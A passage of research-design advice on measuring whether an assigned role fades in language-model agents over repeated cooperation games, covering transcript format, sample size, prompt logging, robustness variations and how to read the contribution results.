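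The transcripts for this test should contain only moves and payoffs, because an agent's earlier remarks about being a steward could carry over the old role. The researchers should also repeat the test with an invented record of steady cooperation, as Liu and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content. If they also questioned further copies of the agents and rated tone in versions where the agents can talk, the results would show whether a role fades from an agent's words before its choices.

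If contributions have a standard deviation of 7 tokens, 200 games per condition would estimate each average to within about 1 token. The researchers should log every prompt to confirm that the role reached the model. They should also vary details that could produce a result by accident. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) suggests varying the persona's format (prose, list or table), the instructions' description of the game, and the way the prompt presents past rounds.

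Drift would explain lost cooperation if the steward copy's lead in contributions over the copy with no role shrank during the game, and if repeating the role restored that lead but the unrelated sentence did not. If contributions fell equally in all three copies, the cause would be the history or the game itself. If the trader copy's contributions rose towards those of the copy with no role, drift would have made the trader copy more cooperative.
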